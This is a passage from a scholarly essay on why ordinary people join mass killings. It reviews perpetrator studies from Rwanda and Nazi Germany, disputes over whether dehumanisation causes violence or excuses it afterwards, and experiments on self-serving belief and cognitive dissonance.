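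Fear and pressure are also the best excuses a killer could offer. Rwandan law gave shorter sentences to prisoners who confessed, and the new government taught that bad leaders had set a united people against one another. So a prisoner had reason to describe himself as frightened and misled. Other interviews have the same weakness. Many of the former killers in Rwanda and Cambodia whose accounts Emilie Caspar analysed said they had simply followed orders. For *Transforming ordinary people into killers*, Scull, Mbonyingabo and Kotb (2016) interviewed seventeen convicted Hutu men, who spoke of fear and of hostile messages about Tutsis early in life.

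Interviewing only killers also can't show how they differed from neighbours who stayed at home. Omar McDoom, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, surveyed both. *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict* (McDoom 2012) reports the answers of 294 Rwandans, 104 of whom had committed violence. He gave more weight to answers that went against the speaker's interest, such as complaints about past Tutsi rule made under a government that Rwandans widely saw as pro-Tutsi. He also asked what other people had thought, since that is easier to answer honestly.

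Hostile beliefs were common in McDoom's sample. About 59 per cent said that Tutsis came from outside Rwanda, and just over 70 per cent said that the old Tutsi kings had favoured their own group. When asked who people had seen as the enemy during the genocide, about 70 per cent said all Tutsis, and another 21 per cent said all Tutsis and some others. But many who held such views had killed nobody. McDoom concludes that fear of the rebels turned Hutus against Tutsis as a group but did not determine who became a killer, and that opportunity mattered more. In a separate study, he found that people who lived near other killers were more likely to kill.

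The survey took place in 2003, nine years after the killing, so it can't establish what people believed beforehand. Some may have come to hate Tutsis in order to live with what they had done. McDoom (2021) includes "ex post radicalization" (radicalisation after the event) among the ten claims he sets out in *The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*. The boy who throws a stone because his friends do, and afterwards decides that the lender deserved it, would be a mild example.

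### Four communities in April 1994

Dates are better evidence than memories of motives, because different witnesses' accounts of them can be compared. In *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, McDoom (2005) reconstructed events in four small communities, two in the north, near the war, and two in the south.

In one northern community, the authorities, soldiers and villagers had been attacking Tutsis since 1992, and they killed almost all who remained within two days of the president's death in April 1994. In the other northern community, Tutsis had already fled or died by 1991. In the two southern communities, killing began only thirteen days after the president's death in one and eighteen days after it in the other. At first Hutus and Tutsis there guarded their hills together, while some local officials appealed for calm. Then the new president visited one of the southern districts, its mayor changed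 sides, and a massacre at the parish church began at once. In the second southern community, men formed attack groups as soon as district officials arrived to ask where the Tutsis were.

Beliefs about Tutsi history can't have changed much in those two weeks, but the authorities' position did, which is strong evidence that permission mattered. McDoom thinks the older beliefs were also necessary, because without them an order to kill neighbours would have made no sense. That is plausible, but all four communities held such beliefs, so he could not compare them with a place that lacked them. He also had no case in which the mayor held out.

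People also learned whom to fear by watching the attacks. Leopold, a southerner who later worked for his community court, remembered seeing smoke from burning houses on nearby hills. Hutus and Tutsis were equally frightened until they learned that the houses belonged to Tutsis. Then Hutus grew less afraid, and people soon began killing their neighbours' cows for meat. A northern shopkeeper recalled deciding that his Tutsi neighbours must have been involved in the rebel invasion because they had not warned him of it, taking the absence of evidence as proof of guilt, as the accusers in Norwich had.

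The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii put more weight on personal ties. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network's *Fujii, Lee Ann. Killing Neighbors*, she interviewed people in prisons and two rural communities, and concentrated on the lowest-ranking killers, whom she called "joiners". In Scoop's *Rwanda*, a report of her findings from 2005, she said that joiners and victims had often been friends, and that groups killed where individuals did not. One man, whom she called Olivier, belonged to a killing group but, when away from it, helped a Tutsi boy escape the mob.

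It is hard to see why Olivier would save the boy if he sincerely believed that all Tutsis were about to murder his family. The story flatters him, but if it is true, he did not need to believe this to take part. Fujii compared such people to actors performing a script. They described the violence in ethnic terms because those were the terms available. In *Shades of truth and lies* (2010), she argued that even unreliable testimony is useful, because evasions and silences show what people feel able to say. That helps a researcher understand Rwanda at the time of the interview, but it is less help in finding out what a man believed when he joined the group.

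### Ideas that work on half-believers

In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that even if many killers had mixed motives and weak beliefs, it doesn't follow that ideology was only a pretext. He thinks both sides of the debate have assumed that ideas matter only if they produce fanatics. One side looks for fanatics and finds some, while the other counts how few there are and dismisses ideas altogether. He defines ideology broadly, as a distinctive political worldview, and describes several ways an ideology can contribute to killing.

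Some people sincerely want the killing because of what they believe. Others join in for reasons such as ambition or loyalty to friends, but accept the official justification enough to feel that what they are doing is permissible. A third group may not believe it at all, but finds it safer to go along with the institutions around them that act on it. Leader Maynard argues that social pressure alone doesn't explain which way it pushes this group. At Józefów, the policemen's loyalty to one another could have held them together in refusing, but it made them kill Jews because their state, acting on its beliefs about Jews, had given them this task.

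The ideas that do this are usually ordinary claims about security: that the victims are dangerous, that they have committed crimes, that they are not part of the community, that killing them is brave, that it will bring great benefits, and that nothing else will work. Most people already accept that a state may use force against dangerous enemies. A demonising story persuades them that unarmed neighbours are such enemies, without changing their morals. In the earlier inequality, the same claim can raise *p* for a believer and *j* for someone who only needs an excuse.

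Leader Maynard also rejects the view that such stories merely cover up self-interest or old hatred. In 2017 many people in Myanmar supported the violent expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. One village administrator, who had never met a Muslim and so can hardly have had a personal quarrel with one, thanked Facebook for giving him "the true information". But a Buddhist abbot complained that the Rohingya had stolen "our land, our food and our water", a grievance about interests, whether or not it was true. And these people supported the violence rather than committing it.

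The theory is hard to test because it allows ideology to work through believers, half-believers and nonbelievers, so almost any killer's testimony will fit. Leader Maynard responds by comparing governments in similar crises. During the First World War the Ottoman leaders feared that Armenians would side with Russia, and they destroyed the Armenian population, although most Armenians had not sided with Russia. Other empires also feared their minorities but did not exterminate them. He attributes the difference to what the Ottoman leaders believed about Armenians and security. The comparison is reasonable, but the empires differed in many other ways, including how badly their wars were going.

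### Leaders and followers

Leader Maynard thinks that leaders usually start mass killings, and that sincere believers are more common among them than among the people who carry out their orders. He knows of few cases in which the public pushed reluctant leaders into it. Followers still matter, because soldiers sometimes refuse to attack civilians, as they did in Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011. But we can't learn why anyone chose the policy from studies of the rank and file, such as Browning's or Straus's. Even if Browning's reservists killed to conform, the men who sent them may have acted out of conviction.

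Private documents suggest that Nazi leaders believed what they said about Jews. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a unit that murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, smuggled a letter to his wife out of prison after the war. He described the Jews as "demons at work, engaged in a struggle against us", and asked what else he could have done. He may have wanted her good opinion, but he was not writing for a judge. In December 1941 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that Hitler had told party leaders that his earlier prophecy of the Jews' annihilation was not just a phrase. Kershaw considers the diaries indispensable but warns that Goebbels meant to publish them as a heroic story. But Hitler had already called for the death penalty for Jews in a speech in 1920, when he was almost unknown.

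In Germany, the leaders seem to have believed in a Jewish conspiracy more firmly than many of the men who killed for them. This is nearly the opposite of Voltaire's picture, in which cynical knaves lead sincere fanatics. But it doesn't show whether Hitler's belief in the conspiracy caused his hatred of Jews or resulted from it.

Rwanda's leaders look more like Voltaire's knaves. McDoom reports a scholarly consensus that a small elite chose genocide to keep power it was about to lose through a peace agreement. On RTLM, politicians told listeners that the rebels wanted to restore Tutsi rule and undo the revolution of 1959. The leaders' motive came before the killings and is easy to identify without looking at them, as the motive-first account requires. But the war was real, and McDoom warns against assuming that leaders only manipulate fear and never feel it. The broadcasts can't show whether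 the politicians felt it, because the speakers wanted to frighten their audience.

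## Dehumanisation as cause or excuse

RTLM's presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, and one of the German policemen Goldhagen quoted had believed that Jews were "criminals and subhumans". Many philosophers and psychologists think that such language helps to explain the killing. Most people find it hard to kill another person and easy to kill a cockroach, so propaganda that convinces them their neighbours are something like vermin should make the neighbours easier to kill. But the policeman's two accusations fit together badly, because a subhuman creature might be disgusting or dangerous, but only a human being can be a criminal.

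*Dehumanisation* means seeing or describing people as less than human or lacking human qualities. If people do this before they attack, and it makes them less reluctant to do so, it is one way words could lead to atrocities. If they do it afterwards, to live with what they have done, it is an excuse, which is closer to what Mercier would expect.

### Less than human, or less human

Researchers disagree about what dehumanisation is. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks that dehumanising people means regarding them as subhuman creatures, and that this is all or nothing. Speaking to the psychologist Harriet Over in *Dehumanisation paves the way for the very worst things…* (2021), he contrasted this with the psychologist Nick Haslam's theory, in which dehumanised people are seen as less human, to varying degrees.

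Haslam asked people which traits set humans apart from other species and which are part of human nature. People who think a group lacks the first kind, such as refinement, civility and reason, are likening it to animals. Those who think it lacks the second kind, such as warmth, openness and emotional depth, are likening it to machines. The Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues found that people attribute emotions they think only humans have, such as pride, guilt and remorse, more to their own group than to outgroups. They called this *infrahumanisation*.

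Some experiments and surveys link dehumanising attitudes to support for harm. Americans who rated Arabs as less highly evolved were more likely to favour discrimination against them. In another study, white Americans who had just seen words related to apes were more willing to condone police violence against a suspect, but only if he was black. Surveys like the first can't show whether the dehumanising or the hostility came first, because a person who already wants to keep Arabs out of the country has a reason to rate them low.

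### Over's seven challenges

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) divides the usual claim into two parts. The first is that people see the victims of group violence as similar to animals or objects, and the second is that they therefore lose their natural reluctance to harm them. Over makes five objections to the first part and two to the second.

People also compare themselves and those they admire to animals. Admirers called Richard I of England the Lionheart, and American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their flag, while Hutu propagandists called Tutsis snakes as an insult. Propagandists also describe their victims in terms that apply only to human beings. In a single piece from 1939, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and beggars. Laboratory tests in which white Americans associate black Americans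 with apes don't show that they think the two are alike, just as a rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.

Over has two other objections to the first part. She thinks that people deny outgroups some mental states but credit them with others. They call drug addicts greedy, for example, and Nazi propagandists called Jews cunning and malicious. She also argues that cunning, greed and spite are as distinctively human as reason and refinement, and that people tend to see more of them in outgroups than in themselves. Over argues that Haslam's lists contain too few such traits because he asked how humans differ from other species. If he had asked how they differ from angels, people would probably have mentioned greed, jealousy and laziness.

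Over doubts that seeing an outgroup as less than human would endanger it, even if people did see it that way. Attackers often act because they think their victims have human faults, such as treachery, and white crowds in the American South presented lynchings as justice for the guilty. Torturers humiliate their victims and make them watch others die, which would be pointless if they saw the victims as rats. People also take good care of many creatures they regard as less than human. Hitler adored his dogs, and the British give far more to the RSPCA, an animal charity, than to Shelter, a charity for homeless people.

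Over has a simpler explanation of animal insults. Calling a group's members lice rather than enemies implies that they are dirty, inferior and all the same, as well as a threat. The choice of animal also suggests how to treat them, since people exterminate cockroaches but put oxen to work. On this view, the speaker wants listeners to hate and fear the group, and doesn't need them to doubt that its members are human.

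The point about humiliation is a good argument against the view that torturers take their victims for animals, but it shows only that the torturer knows his victim can feel shame. He may still think the victim's life is worth much less than his own, which is how Smith defines "less than human". Over's historical examples are also as selective as the ones she criticises, and she admitted that nobody had systematically counted both kinds.

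### Straw men and werewolves

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) argued in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over had attacked a theory that no psychologist holds. They said that dehumanisers see some people as less human than others but do not literally mistake them for animals, and so can also call them traitors without contradiction. Words like "spiteful", they thought, express a low opinion of someone rather than a judgement about how human he is. They also cited evidence that dehumanising a group and disliking it are only moderately correlated, and that each predicts other attitudes independently.

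They conceded in their defence that research on dehumanisation rarely draws conclusions about whether it causes harm, and that some of it examines how people use dehumanisation to justify harm afterwards. This may be a fair description of careful work in psychology, but if so, that work offers little support for the claim that dehumanisation helps to cause massacres. Over replied that Haslam had co-written a chapter called "How dehumanization promotes harm".

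Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, also thought Over had exaggerated the theory, and they found a flaw in her argument about propaganda. If a writer calls his victims thieves, Over takes this as evidence that he sees them as human, but she draws the same conclusion if he calls them rats, since nobody would bother to tell a real rat that it was a rat. On this reasoning, no insult could count as evidence of dehumanisation.

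But Giner-Sorolla and colleagues accepted that her last two objections had some merit. Researchers had assumed, without testing it, that people care about anyone they recognise as having a human mind. Giner-Sorolla's team suggested treating "human" as a category with typical members, who have a human nature, a complex mind, spontaneity, the capacity to suffer and some goodwill towards others. A person can seem typical in one respect but not in another. An animal can suffer but lacks a complex mind, whereas a demon has a complex mind but no goodwill. The team said researchers would have to find out whether people who think of a group as demons also come to think of it as animals.

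Smith thinks people can see a group as both human and not human. His formal reply, *Challenge 8* (2021), urged psychologists to take the historical record seriously, and he has since developed his theory in *Real Dehumanization* (2025). He argues that people can't help recognising another human being when they see one, but that they also defer to experts, as when they accept a physicist's word that a solid chair is mostly empty space. If people they regard as experts tell them that some group is not really human, they believe both the experts and their own eyes. The group then horrifies them, much as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf. When they also think the group is physically dangerous, Smith calls the result "demonizing dehumanization". He thinks it is directed mainly at men, because people see men as the greater physical threat, and points out that at least 97 per cent of the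 more than 4,000 people lynched in the American South were black men.

If Smith is right, the policeman who spoke of "criminals and subhumans" wasn't confused. Like the believers in Voltaire's eleventh letter, Smith's dehumanisers accept a contradiction because an authority told them to, and this makes them readier to do wrong. But Smith's theory needs to explain why some people defer and others don't. If Mercier is right about open vigilance, most people should reject a claim that conflicts so plainly with what they see, unless they already had some reason to want it to be true.

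Over objected that cartoon animals are both human and animal without horrifying anyone, and asked what evidence could prove Smith wrong. Such evidence is hard to identify because, in Smith's theory, dehumanisers alternate between thinking of their victims as human, as subhuman and as monsters, so almost anything they say would fit. Smith accepts that people who expect beliefs to be consistent will interpret the same behaviour differently from those who, like Freud, expect contradictions. He argues that the testimony of killers and survivors should often persuade us that dehumanisation is real. But a killer who says that his victims did not seem human may be describing how he felt at the time or making an excuse afterwards.

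### Do people deny humanity, or only virtue?

Over (2020), in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, suggested some tests of the hypothesis. Her main worry was that the "human" qualities in these experiments were mostly attractive ones. For example, guilt is unpleasant to feel, but people think better of someone who feels it. Participants who say that an outgroup feels little guilt may therefore mean only that its members are not very nice. In one well-known study, people were more willing to answer a stranger's email if it began by expressing disappointment rather than anger. The researchers concluded that people help those who show a distinctively human emotion, but a disappointed stranger may just sound more pleasant than an angry one.

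The solution was to include qualities that are both human and unpleasant, such as spite, scorn and arrogance. People who think an outgroup has less of these too are denying its humanity, while those who think it has more are only thinking badly of it.

Over and her colleagues have since run several experiments along these lines. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) replicated an earlier finding that people want harsher punishments for criminals to whom they attribute fewer human traits. Across its six studies, however, the undesirable traits people saw in an offender predicted the punishment, rather than the human traits they denied him. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) found that animal insults made people readier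 to harm a group by making its members seem less likeable rather than less human. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in research on emotions.

These results count heavily against the subtler measures of dehumanisation, although they come from one group of researchers who doubted the theory beforehand. Some of the theory's defenders now accept part of the criticism. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) concedes that lists of human traits are misleading when something other than dehumanisation explains the ratings. Adults, for instance, credit children with fewer of these traits, but not because they dehumanise them.

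Open statements that a group is less than human may have more effect. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, the Stanford psychologist Alexander Landry and his colleagues combined a meta-analysis, surveys in several cultures and an experiment. They concluded that such attitudes have an especially strong effect on support for violence between groups. This is the best recent evidence for the claim, though supporting violence in a survey is much easier than committing it.

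It is also unclear what people mean by such ratings. Psychologists often show participants a drawing in which an ape gradually becomes an upright human, and ask them to place groups along it. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* (2021) asked Americans who had given illegal immigrants low ratings to explain why, and sorted 123 of their answers. Many answers were about breaking the law rather than dislike. Some people took back their ratings or said they misunderstood the scale. So a person who places immigrants near the apes may be condemning them as wrongdoers, which implies seeing them as humans who are responsible for their actions.

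### Before the killing or after it

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, tested whether people dehumanise victims after the event. In one of their three studies, participants read a story in which many extraterrestrials died, and humans either were or were not responsible. They then rated how far the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. Participants who read that humans had killed the aliens thought the aliens felt fewer of the distinctively human emotions. The pattern was broadly the same when British participants rated Indigenous Australians, and when Americans of European descent rated Native Americans. Knowing that many had died did not produce the effect unless participants' own group was to blame. Participants whose group was to blame also felt more collective guilt, but this was unrelated to how far they dehumanised the victims.

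None of these participants had killed anyone or could have gained by it. They learned of the deaths before they gave their ratings, which is the order we would expect if dehumanisation is an excuse. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggested that dehumanisation helps people recover their peace of mind when their group's conduct threatens their view of themselves.

The effect may not be reliable, though. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, pointed out that the crucial result in the study of aliens was on the edge of statistical significance. The evidence from a second set of studies, in which Serbs rated Bosnian Muslims and Chileans of European descent rated Indigenous Chileans, was weaker still. Brennan and colleagues then ran three studies. British people read about the effects of climate change on residents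 of Lagos in two of them, and about workers in the fast-fashion industry in the third. Some read that people in Britain were responsible for the harm, and others that somebody else was. The two groups did not differ in how far they credited the victims with distinctively human emotions. Those who read about any harm thought that the victims felt more unhappy emotions and fewer happy ones.

This is a fair reason to doubt the original finding, but not to reject it. Climate change harms people slowly, and no driver in Britain can identify a victim in Lagos. In the last of the three studies, participants who read that Britain was to blame rated its responsibility at 60 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 among those who read that oil companies were to blame. People who feel only slightly more responsible have little extra to excuse, whereas a man who has just shot his neighbour has far more.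 The sociologist Aliza Luft, whose work Brennan and colleagues discuss, thinks that dehumanising language spreads during mass violence partly because it relieves killers' guilt.

An earlier study, *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022), used Nazi propaganda to examine whether dehumanisation came before mass violence. The researchers used software to count two kinds of words in passages about Jews from 140 pieces of propaganda published between November 1927 and April 1945. *Experience* words refer to feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and *agency* words refer to thought and intention, such as "plan". The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when the Germans began to murder Jewish civilians indiscriminately in the east.

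In the years before July 1941, experience words became gradually rarer in passages about Jews, while agency words hardly changed. The fall was small, about two thirds of a percentage point of all words over nearly fourteen years. In other passages from the same propaganda, both kinds of words became more common over this period, so a general change in style doesn't explain the fall. Words for negative emotions showed no trend, so the propaganda hadn't simply become more hostile. After July 1941, agency words became more common in passages about Jews. Words such as "plans", "evil" and "infernal" appeared more often, and "benevolent" less often.

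Landry and colleagues suggest that before the mass murder began, the propagandists played down the suffering of Jews, which could have weakened readers' sympathy. After it began, the propagandists presented Jews as demons who were intelligent but morally subhuman. Landry and colleagues think this change may have given the killers, many of whom felt revulsion, an excuse for what they were doing, or may have reflected fear as the war against the Soviet Union went badly.

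The evidence for the second step is weaker than it looks. The jump in agency words was not specific to Jews, since they rose by 0.47 percentage points in passages about Jews and by 0.45 points in the other passages. The only difference came afterwards, when agency words may have kept rising in passages about Jews but stopped rising elsewhere. The archive also had too little text for 152 of the 210 months, most of them before 1941, and Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than conclusive. Nazi writers had called Jews cunning conspirators long before 1941, so the propagandists didn't invent the accusation to explain the shootings.

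Better data would still leave the main question open. A change in propaganda before a massacre may mean that the words prepared people for it, or that leaders had already decided on violence and chose their words to suit it. To distinguish these, we would need to know when readers changed their minds, which word counts don't measure.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

People hurt others for different reasons, and dehumanisation may affect only some kinds of violence. Valdesolo, Graham and Rai (2017) distinguished *instrumental* violence, which is a means to some other goal, from *moral* violence, which the attacker thinks the victim deserves. In their surveys, people who thought victims had less capacity to think and feel were more willing to support sweatshops, experiments on animals and drone strikes that also kill civilians. But they were no more willing to support the death penalty,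 killing in war or drone strikes on terrorists.

Valdesolo and colleagues also used imaginary cases in which they controlled how they described the victim. Dehumanising language made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not to harm him for behaving immorally. Imagining the harm also changed how participants saw the victim. Those who imagined harming a stranger for money began to see him as less human without any prompting, whereas those who imagined punishing him did not. When they imagined punishing a stranger who had seemed less than fully human, they came to see him as more human. Someone who wants revenge wants the victim to suffer and to understand why, which requires a victim with a mind.

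The experiment about money shows that causation runs in both directions. People with something to gain dehumanise the person in their way, as the motive-first account predicts, and dehumanising language then makes them readier to act. But the participants only imagined what they would do to strangers, with no real money or victim involved.

Not all the evidence fits this division. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013), people who were more outraged by a crime saw the offender as less human, and those who saw him as less human wanted harsher sentences, regardless of how outraged they were. Valdesolo and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect no such link, since sentencing is a form of punishment. How much participants liked the offender did not explain the link either. But liking someone is not the same as attributing particular vices to him,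 and when Brennan, Enock and Over took account of undesirable traits in their 2024 study, dehumanisation no longer predicted punishment.

If the distinction is roughly right, dehumanising a victim reduces *m*, the moral objection in the earlier inequality, but gives nobody a reason to attack. The reduction could be enough to make Person A, who has a grudge, attack a victim whom nobody has accused of anything. But B and C have nothing to gain and have not been told of a threat, so they would stay at home even if their objection fell to zero.

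A demonising story can provide that reason. If B comes to believe that the lender's people are poisoning children, he has a reason to stop them and punish them. He doesn't need to think of them as animals, and if Valdesolo and colleagues are right, he will think of them as responsible human beings. The victims' supposed intelligence makes the story more frightening, which is why Smith says that a theory in which dehumanised people are seen as having lesser minds can't explain Auschwitz.

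Propagandists usually deny their victims' humanity and present them as a threat at the same time. Rwandans had used "cockroaches" for armed Tutsi exiles since the 1960s, so on RTLM the word meant an enemy as well as an insect. Landry and colleagues found that words about health and purity also became more common in Nazi propaganda about Jews before the Holocaust, and *The (moral) language of hate* (2023) reports that purity was prominent in the moral vocabulary of such propaganda. Describing people as an infection does both, because an infection has no rights or feelings and is also a threat.

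Even so, Mercier's reversal of Voltaire's maxim fits dehumanising better than demonising. People who gain from harming others, such as slave owners or the buyers of cheap clothes, already have a motive and need only to feel less bad about the harm. Over wrote that if dehumanisation is merely an excuse, it explains little about the causes of hostility between groups. That is probably true of hostility but less true of violence, because someone may need an excuse before he can act on a wish he already has, as Sykes and Matza argued about delinquents. Demonising can create a motive in a person who had none, as the persuasion-first account requires, but these studies don't show how often it does.

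The distinction affects what might prevent violence. Researchers have tried to reduce hostility by encouraging people to think of outgroups as fully human. Over warned that this could backfire if it leads people to dwell on the outgroup's supposed malice. Reminding a man that the lender loves his children might stop him from burning the lender's house to cancel a debt. It is unlikely to stop him if he believes the lender has murdered someone else's children, because he already sees the lender as a guilty human being.

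## Experiments that change the motive or the belief

Valdesolo and colleagues asked people to imagine hurting a stranger for money. Economists have gone further by letting people take a stranger's money and then asking what they think of him. The experimenters choose at random who can take a lot and who can take only a little, so if the two groups end up with different opinions of their partners, the chance to gain more must have caused the difference. Historians can't test a medieval debtor's opinion of his lender this way. Other researchers have done the reverse, changing what people believe about an outgroup and then measuring how ready they are to harm it.

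### Taking a stranger's tokens

In Molière's comedy *Les Femmes savantes* (1672), a servant complains that whoever wants to drown his dog accuses it of rabies. The proverb expresses the motive-first account, almost a century before Voltaire's letter. The economists Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011) used it as the epigraph to an early version of *Conveniently Upset*, their experiment on whether people think worse of someone when they can gain by taking from him.

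In an experiment with pairs of Argentine students, each student earned ten tokens by doing a simple task. One student, the allocator, then decided how to divide the pair's twenty tokens, while the other, the seller, chose the price at which the experimenters would buy both students' tokens. The seller could choose a high price, or a lower one plus a payment that only he received. A seller who took the payment enriched himself at the allocator's expense, like an official who sells a state company cheaply in return for a bribe.

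Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two. The allocators knew that the sellers were unaware of these limits and so had no reason to treat the two groups differently. Even so, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) found that allocators with the higher limit thought worse of their sellers. In the second of their two games, 85 per cent of those who could take eight tokens believed that their own seller had taken the private payment, compared with 48 per cent of those who could take two. The higher-limit group also guessed that more of the sellers in the room had taken it, although a correct guess earned a prize.

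*On self-serving strategic beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2020) repeated the second game in Zurich with 106 allocators and found a similar gap. It also asked 55 neutral observers, who had read the instructions but had no tokens at stake, to guess what the sellers had done. The table gives the average guess of how many sellers took the payment, and how many did.

| Experiment | Allocators who could take 2 | Allocators who could take 8 | Neutral observers | Sellers who took the payment |
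|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues, first game | 49% | 69% | not asked | 75% |
| Di Tella and colleagues, second game | 48% | 64% | not asked | 66% |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

The allocators with the most to gain judged their sellers fairly accurately in all three games, while those with little to gain thought too well of them. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people enjoy leaving money to someone who deserves it, so an allocator who has to leave the seller most of his tokens likes to think the seller is honest. An allocator who can take the tokens has less reason to hold this flattering view and gives it up.

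This supports the motive-first account only in part. The farmer's debt might similarly make him stop giving the lender the benefit of the doubt, so that he resists the rumour about the wells less. But Mercier says that wanting to do harm makes people believe absurdities, and here the chance to gain made people more accurate.

The gap might also have nothing to do with excuses. An allocator who can take only two tokens may forget that the seller doesn't know this, and so expect the seller to feel safe and behave well. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because each neutral observer read the instructions for only one of the two limits, and their guesses did not depend on which limit they read about.

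The result is also fragile. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the first game with 118 people in Cologne, using more neutral wording and telling allocators their limit from the start. The finding reversed, with 86 per cent of those who could take two tokens thinking that their seller had taken the payment, against 57 per cent of those who could take eight. In fact 80 per cent of the sellers had taken it. Verrina also describes a replication by Ahumada and colleagues that found a weak effect on what allocators thought of their own seller and none on their guess about sellers in general. If a motive to think badly of someone strongly affected belief, the effect should not depend so much on how the experimenters word the instructions.

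Ging-Jehli and colleagues also designed a game about fear. Two players each had ten chips, worth two Swiss francs apiece. The first could take as many of the second's chips as she liked. The second could then take chips from her, but he had to spend half a chip for each one he took, so he could take nothing if he had no chips left. The first player could therefore protect herself by taking everything. If she was greedy rather than afraid, she could still tell herself that the other player would have robbed her.

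Of the 80 first players, 50 took everything. Asked what their partner would have done if they had taken nothing, they expected to lose about eight chips, whereas the players who took less expected to lose about four. The higher guess need not be an excuse, because the first players as a group did not reliably overestimate what their partners would take. On average they expected a partner they had spared to take 6.7 chips, neutral observers expected 6.3, and the partners actually chose 5.6. The first players' guess was not reliably different from either figure, so people in the game could strike first without exaggerating the danger. Perhaps the players who took everything were the most afraid, or perhaps greedy people expect others to be greedy too. Most of the Rwandan prisoners Straus surveyed also said that they had struck first out of fear.

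### Arguing a side drawn by lot

People may also want to believe something because they have to persuade others of it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this in 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers assign each team a side at random and give it fifteen minutes to prepare. Before the debaters knew the subject, the two sides held the same beliefs about the relevant facts.

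The two sides already disagreed at the end of the fifteen minutes, before anyone had made a speech. Debaters thought a fact that helped their case was about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. One such fact, for a motion against free movement in the European Union, concerned how many British people thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. Debaters were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their own side would win in other rooms. Neither an hour of listening to the opposing case nor raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros changed either gap much. On two of the study's three measures, debaters' assigned side divided them more than their politics did.

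This is good evidence for Williams's suggestion that people who spread an accusation may come to believe it. The debaters had not chosen their side and could drop it the same afternoon. A journalist like Krushevan in Kishinev argued the same side for years, to readers who admired him for it, so his beliefs had much more time to shift. Nobody has measured whether the effect grows over years.

But the shift was small, only about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies, and one of those earlier effects had already halved when other researchers repeated the study. In the earlier inequality, person B attacks once he is more than 75 per cent sure of the accusation, so a shift of 7 points would change his decision only if he were already close to that. The debaters' new beliefs also had little effect on their donations. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to divide money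 between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion, the side they had just prepared made no clear difference. Mercier and Altay would expect this, though many online debaters may have rushed the question, which came last and was the most complicated.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters changed their minds partly because they had collected more arguments for their own side than for the other. If so, their motive determined which arguments they looked for, and those arguments then persuaded them. A farmer who sets out to convince the magistrate that the lender is a poisoner would likewise collect suspicious facts about the lender, and could persuade himself in the process.

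### Thinking less of the victim

In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they often relieve it by changing one of the thoughts. Someone who thinks he is decent but knows that he has hurt an innocent person can decide either that he is not decent or that the victim is not innocent.

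In a 1960 experiment by Keith Davis and Edward Jones, students listened to an interview with another student, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and then read him a harsh verdict on his character that the experimenters had written. The students came to like him less if they had felt free to refuse and did not expect to meet him later and explain. David Glass (1964) raised some students' opinion of themselves and lowered that of others, then had them give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Those who thought well of themselves and felt that they had a choice liked the victim less afterwards. Those with a low opinion of themselves did not, presumably because being cruel conflicted less with how they saw themselves.

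The participants in these experiments had nothing against the victim beforehand and became hostile only after doing harm. The same would be true of the young man who threw a stone at the lender's house because his friends did.

Davis and Jones thought choice was essential, because someone with no alternative can see himself as a passive victim of fate. By this reasoning, Major Trapp's offer at Józefów should have made hatred more likely, because the older men who stayed after learning they could step out had more to explain to themselves than men acting under a threat.

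The theory's claim about choice has not held up well. Greenwald and Ronis complained in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* (1978) that psychologists had changed the theory so much that it was arguably a different one, about protecting self-esteem rather than keeping one's thoughts consistent. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a trial in 39 laboratories, in which almost 5,000 participants wrote essays for a policy they opposed. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, but those who felt free to refuse moved no further than those who did not. The debaters in Schwardmann's study could not choose their side, and they too came to favour it. People seem to come to believe what they argue, though perhaps not because they feel responsible for it.

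The trial in 39 laboratories had no victims, so it casts doubt on Davis, Jones and Glass's explanation but not directly on their findings. Their experiments were small, and later research on harm appears mixed. Brennan and colleagues, for example, did not find that people dehumanised their own group's victims. In Melvin Lerner's experiments in the 1960s, people who only watched a stranger apparently receiving shocks also thought less of her if they could not help her. Lerner concluded that people want to believe the world is just. Onlookers who have done nothing wrong may therefore come to despise victims too, which would help killers whose neighbours are watching.

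### An excuse that other people will accept

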